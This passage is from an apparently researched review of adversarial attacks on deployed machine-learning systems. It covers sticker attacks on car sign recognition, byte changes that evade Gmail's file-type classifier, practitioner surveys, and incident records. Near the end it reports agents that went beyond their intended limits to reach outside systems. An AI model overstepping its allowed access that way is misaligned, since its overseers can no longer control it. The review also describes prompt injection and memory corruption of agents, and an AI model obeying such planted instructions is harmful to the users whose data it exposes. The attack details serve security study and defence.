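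More capable models also help attackers. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences against adversarial examples on their own. The agent that did best on simplified, exercise-style defences broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real ones. An agent with a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Those models are now nearly two years old. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did significantly worse without access to the earlier methods, so they were partly refining human ideas. The results still weaken Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, and a defence may now have to survive many more attempts than before.

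### What the record implies for aligning AI with human values

Salvatore and colleagues see the history of adversarial examples as a "cautionary tale" for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. People agree almost completely about which photographs show a cat, yet after more than a decade no network reproduces that judgement across all possible images. A well-aligned system would have to behave well across an even larger range of images and texts, on matters where people often disagree. They conclude that alignment may be even harder, and propose adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for it.

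The size of the input space is a weak reason for pessimism, because nearly all possible images are noise that no system will ever receive. Size matters when something searches the space for bad inputs, as an attacker does and as training can. If developers train an AI system to maximise another network's rating of its behaviour, the system may find behaviour that earns a high rating without being good, much as PGD finds images that score highly as cats without showing a cat. The analogy is therefore stronger for systems subject to such a search than for systems in ordinary use.

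The image benchmarks are also stricter than most real situations. They require an immediate answer to every image, while an assistant can ask a question, decline a task or have its actions checked by someone else. Part of the benchmarks' difficulty comes from images whose labels are no longer correct.

Because robust networks can still disagree with people, Reznik and colleagues recommend measuring robustness and agreement separately. Solving the warm-up problem might therefore teach researchers less about alignment than Salvatore's group hopes. Conversely, a system could share people's categories and values in nearly every situation and still have a few weaknesses that a determined attacker could find.

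KataGo's developers could specify exactly what they wanted, which was to win games of Go. It lost because it misjudged certain positions, not because it was pursuing another goal. Its defeats are good evidence that a very capable system can be unreliable against an opponent who studies it, and an aligned system would also need to be reliable against such opponents. They are much weaker evidence about whether developers can give a system the right goals.

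## Tests of adversarial examples on commercial products

In benchmark tests, researchers feed altered images directly into a network and count every wrong label as a success. In a product, the network is one of many components, and an attacker gains little unless the whole product does something wrong. Researchers therefore distinguish model-level success, where the network gives a wrong output, from system-level success, such as a car running a stop sign or a mail service delivering a virus.

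### From a classifier to a car

In the best-known physical attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). The classifier gave that label to every test photograph taken in the laboratory and to 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car.

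A change to a real object, unlike a change to an image file, has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. A camera may not register a very faint pattern, printers can't reproduce every colour, and the attacker can't control the background. Eykholt and colleagues therefore searched for one pattern that worked across many photographs of the sign in different conditions. The stickers are plainly visible, but they look like ordinary graffiti, and people still see a stop sign.

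This was still much easier than attacking a product. The group had trained the classifier itself and knew its weights, and the classifier received images already cropped to the sign. A commercial car has to find the sign in a street scene. Its manufacturer usually keeps the model secret, so an attacker has to design the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the car's model. The car also films the sign many times as it approaches, and its software can combine the results over time or check them against other sensors.

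Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector also make a car fail to stop. They printed stop signs with attacks from earlier papers, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and recorded how often each of four detectors found the sign. They then gave a simulated car the same detection rates, along with realistic software for tracking, planning and control. The detectors missed the sign in 5% to 71% of frames on average, depending on the attack and the detector, but the simulated car stopped in time in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

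The attacks mostly hid the sign while it was still far away. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack was effective beyond 20 metres, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, which was early enough for the car to stop.

The 71% figure also overstates the stickers' effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and that detector never found even a clean sign more than 20 metres away. Averaged the same way, the miss rate for the clean sign was 66%, so the stickers added only about five percentage points.

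Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for how large the sign looks at each distance and when the car has to brake. The share of runs in which the car failed to stop rose from zero to around 70%. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) also cites a demonstration in which patches on the road made a lane-centring system steer a car out of its lane before a driver could have reacted. The rest of the car therefore protects against many attacks designed for the model alone, but not necessarily against those designed for the whole system.

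### Hiding traffic signs from commercial cars

A simulated car can't show how well the secret models in real cars resist attacks, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent cars for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Each car recognises traffic signs with a camera and displays them to the driver. The researchers listed five cars (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but did not reveal which four they had tested.

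One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, so the researchers had five functions to attack. They used RP₂ (from Eykholt's group), SIB and FTE, three published attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. They designed each attack on two substitute models, which made 30 combinations of function, attack and model. They tried each combination three times, driving towards the sign at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

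Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three trials, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models.

An attack's results in its original paper poorly predicted whether it would work on these cars. FTE had a reported transfer rate of 89.8% and had worked on one unidentified car in its inventors' test, but it failed on all four cars here. RP₂ had a reported transfer rate of only 18.9% but produced one of the two successes.

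With only three attempts per combination, an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 combinations may work occasionally. But because all 84 attempts failed, it is very unlikely that many of them work often. The group also had to rebuild the attacks because the original code wasn't public. In tests on academic models, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better.

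Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it includes every car sold by five brands. The group tested only one model from each of four brands, and models from the same brand may use different systems.

An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The driver could still see the sign through the windscreen, and the group did not test whether anyone would have failed to stop. The danger would be greater if the car obeyed signs by itself or the driver relied on the display. But the test shows that someone without inside knowledge can reliably disable a safety feature in at least one car from a leading brand. The group reported its results to all four manufacturers.

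### How remembering a sign changes the odds

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers tested how long the cars store a detected sign. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these systems store a sign until the car has passed its location.

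When a single detection is enough for a car to register a sign, hiding a sign becomes harder and faking one becomes easier. Suppose a car checks five frames as it approaches, and an attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work in all five frames, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. To make the car register a sign that isn't there, it has to work in at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The average success rate per frame would be 50% for both attacks.

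The formulas in the study generalise this example. If the car can see the sign over a distance d, drives at speed v and must detect the sign for a time t to store it, it has m = d/(vt) chances. If a hiding attack works at each chance with probabilities h₁ to hₘ, and a faking attack with probabilities a₁ to aₘ, then

hiding succeeds with probability h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

faking succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₘ)

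For five chances, the group also calculates a difference of up to 93.8 percentage points between faking and hiding.

The group then applied the formulas to frame-by-frame results from academic models. The table shows how often each attack hid a stop sign in single frames, and how often it would hide the sign from a car with this kind of memory. The "known model" is the one the attack was designed for. The figures for other models are averages over six models.

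| Hiding attack | Single frames, known model | With memory, known model | Single frames, other models | With memory, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack meant to hide a sign fails if it works poorly at any one range of distances. RP₂ worked in nearly all frames beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car would almost certainly detect the sign.

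SIB also has a version that fakes signs. In single frames from the known model, hiding signs succeeded about three times as often as faking them. With memory, faking succeeds more often, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. On other models, the predicted rates are 64.2% for faking and 12.4% for hiding. But the group tested only hiding on the cars, so the claim that memory makes real cars easier to fool with fake signs is still a prediction.

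The formulas also treat an attack's chances in each frame as independent. They aren't, because neighbouring frames look similar, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. Hiding a sign should therefore be easier than the formulas predict, and faking one harder. The car tests fit this, since every combination either always worked or never did.

The low speed in the car tests probably made hiding a sign look harder than it would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but only 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. If the car stores a sign after detecting it for one second, and an attack has an 80% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the attack would succeed less than 1% of the time at 5 mph and about 37% of the time at 25 mph.

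Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the failed attacks, but their results give this limited support. The one car without such a memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that failed to show the stop sign had one. Memory could still have an effect, since so few cars were tested, but a simpler explanation for many of the failures is that the cars' models differ too much from the substitute models.

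### Repeated patterns and distance

Signs are only one thing a vehicle has to perceive. It also has to judge how far away obstacles are, and many robots and some vehicles do this with stereo cameras, which are two cameras mounted side by side. A point in the scene appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the shift is larger for nearer points. The distance is

Z = fB / s

where B is the distance between the cameras, f is their focal length in pixels and s is the shift in pixels. If fB is 120, a shift of 12 pixels means that the point is 10 metres away. But if the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 8 or 16 pixels. It would then place the object at 15 or 7.5 metres.

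A team led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system estimated that part of that vehicle was closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

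Other groups have found related problems in commercial depth cameras. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeating a texture works poorly once printed, but that adding regular gaps, which produces stripes, fools an Intel RealSense camera in real conditions. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch on one lens of a commercial stereo camera caused depth errors even though the other lens was clean, so a second camera doesn't guarantee that the system will detect an error in the first. However, an attacker who can reach the camera to scratch a lens could also cover or break it.

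The stripe results are weak evidence about flaws in learned representations, because conventional algorithms, which use no neural network, have the same problem. A repeated pattern makes it unclear which parts of the two images match, and people can misjudge the distance of patterned wallpaper for the same reason. To address this ambiguity, the Florida team made the conventional software recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match. For AI systems, the team changed the models instead of just adding training examples.

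Rampazzi points out that striped fences and similar objects can cause such errors without an attacker, which makes this an ordinary safety problem as well. The team's tests of a real vehicle at a closed facility show that dangerous misjudgements are possible, but they can't show how often these happen in traffic or whether they have caused a crash. The announcement gives no success rates.

### What Microsoft found in its own systems

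Outsiders who test a car or camera can only observe its behaviour, but a team at Microsoft had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) described these systems and concluded that the adversarial examples most researchers study were "not a significant concern for real-world deployments", because most attackers couldn't make small, precise changes to a model's input, and those who could had no reason to keep the changes small.

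The weaknesses the team found often came from the code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, if one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next had to process data it wasn't built for. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed such errors.

Attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the software and the model. Evtimov and colleagues therefore recommended that systems stop responding after several suspicious inputs. This makes attacks harder but doesn't make the network more robust.

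They also found that physical adversarial objects were unstable on video, working in some frames and failing in others, and suggested using this inconsistency to detect attacks. In a car that remembers signs, an attack that works only in some frames would usually fail to hide a sign but might succeed in faking one.

The account is valuable because few outsiders get this kind of access, but it names no product, gives no success rates and is six years old. Its conclusion also depends on what attackers can do to the input. For example, an attacker can choose the exact contents of an email attachment.

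### Misrouting malware in Gmail

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested Gmail with its developers' permission. Gmail checks attachments in stages because its most advanced scanners are too slow to run on every file.

1. A fast scanner looks for the signatures of known malware.
2. File-type classifiers determine what kind of file it is. One of them is a neural network called Magika.
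3. A specialised scanner for that type, such as PDF, looks for less obvious malware.

If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another kind of file, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs. The attacker then doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner. Google had said that Magika allowed specialised scanners to check 11% more files, but Magika's designers had not built it to resist attacks.

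Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published the network's weights, and Gmail used the same ones, so the researchers could run a white-box attack. Changing 5 bytes per file was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of 1,130 files of 113 types. Some of those changes would have damaged the files, so the researchers then changed only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as those in comments. For seven common file types, changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases, and larger changes worked every time.

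Thirteen bytes are less than 1% of what Magika reads, but the small size of the change matters little here because nobody looks at the raw bytes. An attacker could change hundreds as long as the malware still works. The correct label is also clearer than for many altered photographs, since any file that still works as a PDF should be labeled a PDF.

The 90% success rate was measured on Magika, not Gmail. To test the whole system, the group used a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs had not detected. They had to remove its extension because Gmail also had rules based on file extensions, and they changed the file further to evade conventional file-type checks. Gmail then delivered it to their second account.

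This single demonstration showed that malware could get through the whole system, but not how often it would. The recipient also has to open the file, which may not work without an extension. Opening it without one worked on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension. The group targeted no real users, and its test is not evidence that criminals had used the method.

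### The defence that Google deployed

The group next tested how well a private model would protect Gmail, compared with the published one. When they retrained Magika from a different random start, the success rate of attacks that changed 10 bytes fell from about 90% to 35% if the attacker had only one substitute model. Attackers could reverse most of that drop by designing attacks on many substitutes at once. Changing the architecture, or which bytes the model reads, was vulnerable to the same method.

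Adversarial training helped only against changes no larger than those used in training. It also reduced accuracy on normal files from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed 10 bytes, and to below 90% when they changed 15. The group considered this loss of accuracy too large for a service that handles so many files.

The defence that Google adopted is based on AES, a standard encryption method that scrambles data in repeated rounds using a secret key. Gmail's version applies a single round to each block of 16 bytes before passing it to the network. The network is trained on data scrambled with the same key, so it can still learn to recognise file types, but an attacker without the key can't predict how changing a byte will alter the network's input. More rounds would scramble the data more thoroughly, but they would also remove patterns the network uses, which would reduce its accuracy.

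The researchers tested this defence against an attacker who knew the method but not the key. The attacker trained 512 substitute models with other keys. Even when the attacker changed 50 bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google deployed the defended model in Gmail.

The network itself is still not robust in the sense that the image benchmarks measure. Someone with the key and the weights could attack it directly, and changing many bytes at random can cause errors. Nasr and colleagues claim only that publishing Magika no longer gives an attacker an advantage. Unlike the inventors of defences that hid gradients, they don't claim to stop white-box attacks. The protection lasts only while the key stays secret, and it doesn't prevent an attacker from sending many test files to Gmail and learning from the results.

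## Surveys of practitioners and records of real attacks

Researchers have shown that some attacks on commercial products work, but criminals may have no reason to use them. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, stolen models or poisoning (tampering with a model's training data). In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) quote this forecast and argue that real attackers get past machine-learning systems with much simpler methods.

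Nobody keeps a full record of attacks on machine learning systems. The evidence comes from surveys of people who build these systems, one security company's files, and public lists of incidents.

### Attacks that practitioners have seen

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations and found that practitioners lacked the tools to protect machine-learning systems, detect attacks on them or respond. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners what attacks they had encountered. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, social media posts and direct messages to members of Slack communities for machine-learning practitioners.

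One of these communities was for users of a software toolbox for adversarial robustness, and a few people declined to take part because they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to their work. People interested in security are therefore probably overrepresented in the sample, but only 28.7% of participants said they knew about attacks on machine learning.

Twenty-four participants (17.3%) said that their AI systems had been circumvented. When asked for details, nine gave no usable description, six described data breaches and four described ordinary cyberattacks, such as the theft of computing power. Only five (3.6% of the sample) described attacks on machine learning itself.

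Two of the five replies concerned poisoning. One was vague, and the other described workers at a partner company who felt threatened by automation and sabotaged the labelling of training data. The other three concerned evasion, which means misleading a trained model through its inputs. Two of these described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, but the participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The third described people gaming a job-search system. So only one of the 139 participants reported what looks like deliberate evasion, and it may not have involved a slight change to an input.

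The figure of five probably misses some attempts. Another participant, answering a later question, described users who tried different comments to learn what triggered the spam and abuse filters, then shared their findings. This is a black-box attack done by hand, but it is not among the five.

The sample is also too small for a precise estimate. Even if the group had chosen the participants at random, three cases of evasion among 139 people would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 6%. About 35 participants were academics without industry experience, who had little chance of seeing an attack on a deployed product. Leaving them out would raise the rate from 2.2% to at most 2.9%.

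### What practitioners worry about

Grosse and colleagues asked participants about their most pressing security challenges in AI before naming any attack. The researchers counted 52 remarks about data, 35 about conventional cybersecurity and 21 about attacks on machine learning. Seven remarks mentioned poisoning and three mentioned evasion. About half of the participants thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it likely or very likely.

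The group then described evasion to participants and asked how relevant it was. Those who dismissed it mostly said that outsiders could not reach the model's inputs, that the attack did not fit their application or that nobody would have a motive. Six people who considered evasion relevant thought of it as an ordinary fault, such as overfitting, rather than a security problem.

As a check, the researchers included an invented attack, in which altered training data deletes a model that does not exist yet. Participants rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, so their answers were not arbitrary. But some were highly concerned about it, which suggests that part of the reported concern is guesswork. Participants who knew about attacks on machine learning worried more about the real attacks, although they had not encountered significantly more of them.

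### How much access an attacker would have

Whether those who dismissed evasion were right depends on what outsiders can see and do. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners on this question. Only 4.1% worked on systems where an outsider could both submit inputs and obtain the model's weights, as a white-box attack requires. The share was 34.6% for attacks that did not require access to the model.

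The next table compares the number of queries that participants' systems allow with the number needed by eleven published black-box attacks on image classifiers.

| Queries | Participants whose systems allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
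| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse's group concluded that researchers tend to assume attackers can make more queries than real systems allow. But the mismatch is smaller than it appears in the table, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on every system that allows more. About 24% of the participants had such a system.

The 4.1% figure may also be too low. Nearly half of the participants adapted a third party's model to their own data. An attacker who guesses which model a participant started from can prepare an attack on the original that may also work on the adapted version. Participants could also report only the kinds of access they knew about.

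Just over half of the participants worked with at most 1,000 input values per example, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Many business systems may therefore give an attacker fewer small changes to combine, so research on images may not apply as well to them. In a linear classifier, for example, the attacker's advantage over random noise would shrink from 55-fold for a CIFAR-10 image to about 7-fold for a table with 50 columns.

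Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small share of vulnerable systems helps explain why surveys find few incidents. This explanation fits white-box attacks well but is weaker for black-box attacks, since a third of the systems in the sample were open to those in principle.

### Why defences and monitoring are rare

For *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about why companies do not adopt defences, and found three barriers.

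- Employers rarely expect practitioners to learn about attacks on machine learning, and most of the material about them is in research papers. Several participants thought of machine learning and security as completely separate fields.
- Practitioners cannot judge their own risk. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before release or considered doing so, and some misunderstood how the attacks work.
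- Companies do not make clear who is responsible for defending a model. Machine-learning and security teams work apart from each other, other goals take priority, and few defences are ready for use in products.

None of the 21 participants said they monitored their models for attacks. This weakens the survey evidence, because people who do not look for attacks rarely have any to report. Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and did not try to measure how common each barrier is. Companies with large security teams, such as Google, may do much better.

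Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and 15 students for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). The results may not reflect the situation in 2026, since the group recruited some of the professionals at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Five of the 12 had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, which are weaknesses that someone could exploit rather than attacks. About two thirds expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or overall performance.

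Professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but those with a background in machine learning were not. The statistical support is weak because the p-values for education and work experience in security were 0.017 and 0.035, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for the study's six comparisons.

The students tried two hacking exercises, including one in which they poisoned a bakery's chatbot. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. Only one of the 15 students had previously learned about attacks on machine learning from such exercises, which suggests even security enthusiasts rarely come across the subject. Kakkad and colleagues call their evidence exploratory.

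### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

Surveys depend on what people notice and remember, so Apruzzese and colleagues looked directly for traces of attacks. In August 2022, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then turned to a security company that sells a detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords.

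The detector runs several image classifiers on a screenshot of a page. The classifiers identify logos, compare the page's appearance with that of known sites and detect login forms. The system combines the results into a score, then blocks or allows the page. When the score is uncertain, it sends the page to a human analyst.

In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages that appeared to imitate one of the 40 most commonly targeted websites. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The detector was probably uncertain about the others because they were unlike its training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

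The 100 pages used simple tricks. Some showed the company's name in an unusual style or left it out, and others had a blurred, cropped, stretched or missing logo. A few had distracting backgrounds or misspelled login words. Many of these tricks prevent software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. None requires knowing the network's gradients.

These pages resemble adversarial examples in that their makers altered them on purpose and they remain phishing pages. But most of the changes are visible, and some are large. The pages are good evidence that criminals exploit the weaknesses of image classifiers, but they provide no evidence that criminals use the faint patterns researchers study.

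Apruzzese and colleagues examined only pages with uncertain scores, so they may have excluded the most successful attacks. Standard gradient attacks tend to produce confident errors, so a page altered this way would probably get a confident "harmless" score and never reach an analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can reliably tell from a page whether its maker used gradients.

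A 2021 contest showed some of how skilled attackers work when they can see a detector's scores. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, to get past seven detectors that each returned the probability that a page was phishing. Four teams succeeded with every page and detector, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to build copies of the detectors, which takes many queries, but instead relied on their detailed knowledge of how web pages are written. They took the full 42 days. The third-place contestant, who worked alone, needed 608 queries and 12 days.

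Expertise could thus substitute for gradients, though it took a lot of time. The rules also encouraged teams to rely on expertise, because ties went to the team that had made fewer queries. A criminal who could make unlimited queries would have less reason to avoid automated attacks.

Criminals usually get less feedback than the contestants did. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook filters spam in four stages. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, using the kind of neural network researchers usually attack. A spammer whose post disappears cannot tell which stage caught it, so they learn little about how to change the post.

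elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, make a similar argument about systems that search network traffic for intruders. Outsiders cannot normally query these systems or see their gradients, and many measurements of traffic depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change each one freely. For the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system, however, they cite Apruzzese and colleagues. Their agreement on this point is therefore not independent evidence.

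### The MITRE ATLAS cases

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. It includes case studies that researchers often cite as proof that the threat is real. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, re-examined these cases. They left out any that had no other detailed source or that relied only on human effort, then added some well-known studies that claimed to be practical. This gave them eight cases, which they checked for six possible limitations:

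1. The attacker could have reached the same goal more easily in another way.
2. The attack would not have given a real attacker what they wanted.
3. Safeguards outside machine learning would have largely prevented it.
4. Researchers carried it out only in an academic setting, without considering a whole system.
5. Researchers attacked a real or realistic system, but without malice.
6. Outsiders found the weakness and reported it to the owner, who then acted on it.

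The table lists the eight cases. The last column shows whether Raff and colleagues judged that the owner needed a more robust model.

| Case | Limitations | Who was behind it | Robust model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding harmless text to malware to evade the Cylance antivirus program | 6 | Outsiders who reported it | Yes |
| Copying a translation model | 2, 4, 5 | Researchers | No |
| Exposed data and code of a face-recognition service | 6 | Outsiders who reported it | As a second line of defence |
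| Printed patch on a hat to avoid face recognition | 1, 2, 4 | Researchers | No |
| Evading Proofpoint's spam filter with the help of a copied model | 2, 6 | Outsiders who reported it | No |
| Invoice fraud against a Chinese tax office's face check | 3 | Criminals | No |
| Alleged copying of Google's search results by Bing | None | Microsoft, which denied it | No |
| Sound that fools a speaker-verification system | 2, 3, 4 | Researchers | No |

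Only one of the eight cases was clearly malicious. In that case, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to impersonate people and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. The deepfakes were not strictly adversarial examples. Raff and colleagues think in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have been better protection than a more robust network.

The attack on Cylance was one other case that clearly required a robust model, because the company sells its program to the public and anyone can take it apart and study the model. For the exposed face-recognition data, a robust model would have helped only after ordinary security had failed. No case involved both clear malice and a clear need for a robust model.

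The review is good evidence that people overstate what the famous cases prove, but weaker evidence about how much danger there is. Criminals might also have found the weaknesses that researchers found first, so the fifth and sixth limitations are little help in judging future risk. Several of the other judgements depend on what Raff and colleagues think an attacker would want. For example, they consider the attack on the spam filter low-risk because other parts of Proofpoint's system still worked.

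Leaving out attacks that relied only on human effort also lowers the count of malicious cases. In one such attack, Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from them, to post racist messages. If Apruzzese and colleagues are right that real attackers mostly work by hand, this rule excludes the most common kind of attack. Mink and colleagues count Tay among the attacks that have happened, along with the poisoning of VirusTotal, a malware-detection service, and the impersonation of victims to a face-recognition system. None of these is a clear example of a small change to an input either.

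### What the lack of recorded attacks can show

A lack of records is evidence against attacks only if attacks would probably have left at least one record. Suppose victims notice one attack in ten and publish one in ten of those they notice, so each attack has a 1% chance of becoming public. If there had been 100 attacks, the chance that none became public would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 attacks, it would be less than one in 20,000. At these made-up rates, the lack of public records would rule out thousands of attacks but not dozens.

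The real rates could be much lower. Few practitioners monitor their models, and even an expert who examines a suspicious input often cannot tell how someone made it, so unrecognised attacks would go unrecorded however often they happened. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that existing incident-response procedures largely do not cover manipulated inputs, and that there is no clear way to detect the manipulation or identify who is responsible.

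Companies that notice an attack have reasons to keep it quiet. One person Grosse's group contacted in 2022 refused to take part because of confidentiality, and some participants who reported a circumvention would not describe it. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, warn that companies may under-report incidents because they fear exposing their intellectual property. They point to aviation, where reporting is mandatory and those who report are protected. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, found that practical standards were lacking even for collecting AI security incidents.

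However, the phishing pages are direct evidence of what some criminals do, unlike the lack of reported gradient attacks. They show that simple tricks can still confuse a commercial detector. An attacker who can succeed by blurring a logo has little reason to build a copy of the detector and compute its gradients, so gradient attacks were probably rare in phishing, at least in 2022. The pages are weaker evidence about targets where simple tricks fail, or about well-funded attackers who would take care not to be seen.

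### AI agents and the record since 2025

The surveys and the phishing study predate the wide use of AI agents, systems built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps, often with access to email, files and other software. An attacker can write instructions into a web page or document that an agent will read. This requires no gradients and little expertise, and because the agent can act, a successful attack may give the attacker private data or control over other programs. Attackers' preference for easy methods made gradient attacks on phishing detectors unlikely, but it makes attacks on agents more likely.

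Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on the views of 23 experts, report that a large share of the incidents in an OECD database now involve language models and agents, and that many of these are security incidents. They also list vulnerabilities in products from 2025 and 2026, including EchoLeak, which exposed an agent's data, and others in GitHub Copilot and Copilot Studio. A listed vulnerability shows that an attack was possible, but not that a criminal carried it out.

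The same group writes that relatively few incidents have been documented in deployed systems so far, and that attackers have not made large-scale use of sophisticated attacks optimised against a particular model. It bases this on Apruzzese and colleagues and on Grosse's 2023 survey, so the statement mostly repeats older findings. In some of the best-known recent incidents, at OpenAI and Anthropic, agents went beyond their intended limits and gained access to outside systems without an attacker having misled them.

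These developments are only partial evidence against Raff and Apruzzese. Hidden instructions usually add new content to an input instead of slightly altering it, so they are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. They also fit the claim that attackers choose simple methods. But they weaken any argument that models are safe because attacking them takes too much effort.

New laws may not produce a much better record of such attacks. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this duty depends on whether harm occurred, not on whether someone compromised the system. So a company need not report an attack that it stops in time or whose harm nobody traces. The Act also requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but an attacker who gradually corrupts an agent's memory may go unnoticed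 for longer.

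## Why organisations deploy vulnerable models

Companies deploy vulnerable models partly because they know of few attacks on them. Buyers also judge a product mostly by how it handles ordinary inputs, making a model robust is expensive and reduces its accuracy, and safeguards elsewhere in a product can limit the damage from an attack. The strength of these reasons depends on how often attackers try and who bears the losses when they succeed.

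### Products sell on ordinary performance

Raff and colleagues report that only six of the 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed were ready to assign staff to building robust models. One would expect this if customers pay for accuracy. A buyer can easily test a model's accuracy on their own data, but most buyers lack the expertise to find out whether it would withstand an attack.

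The European Commission considered whether companies would make their products accurate and robust without a law. It accepted in its impact assessment that a company "would anyway have to ensure that their product actually works" (quoted in Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). It still wanted rules to make substandard companies improve.

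Companies are under more commercial pressure to improve accuracy than robustness, because a product can work for nearly every customer and still fail whenever someone attacks it. Accuracy on ordinary inputs also affects safety. A driver-assistance system that resists attacks but misreads several more signs in every hundred could cause more accidents than a more accurate system that an attacker could fool.

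### Attackers have easier options

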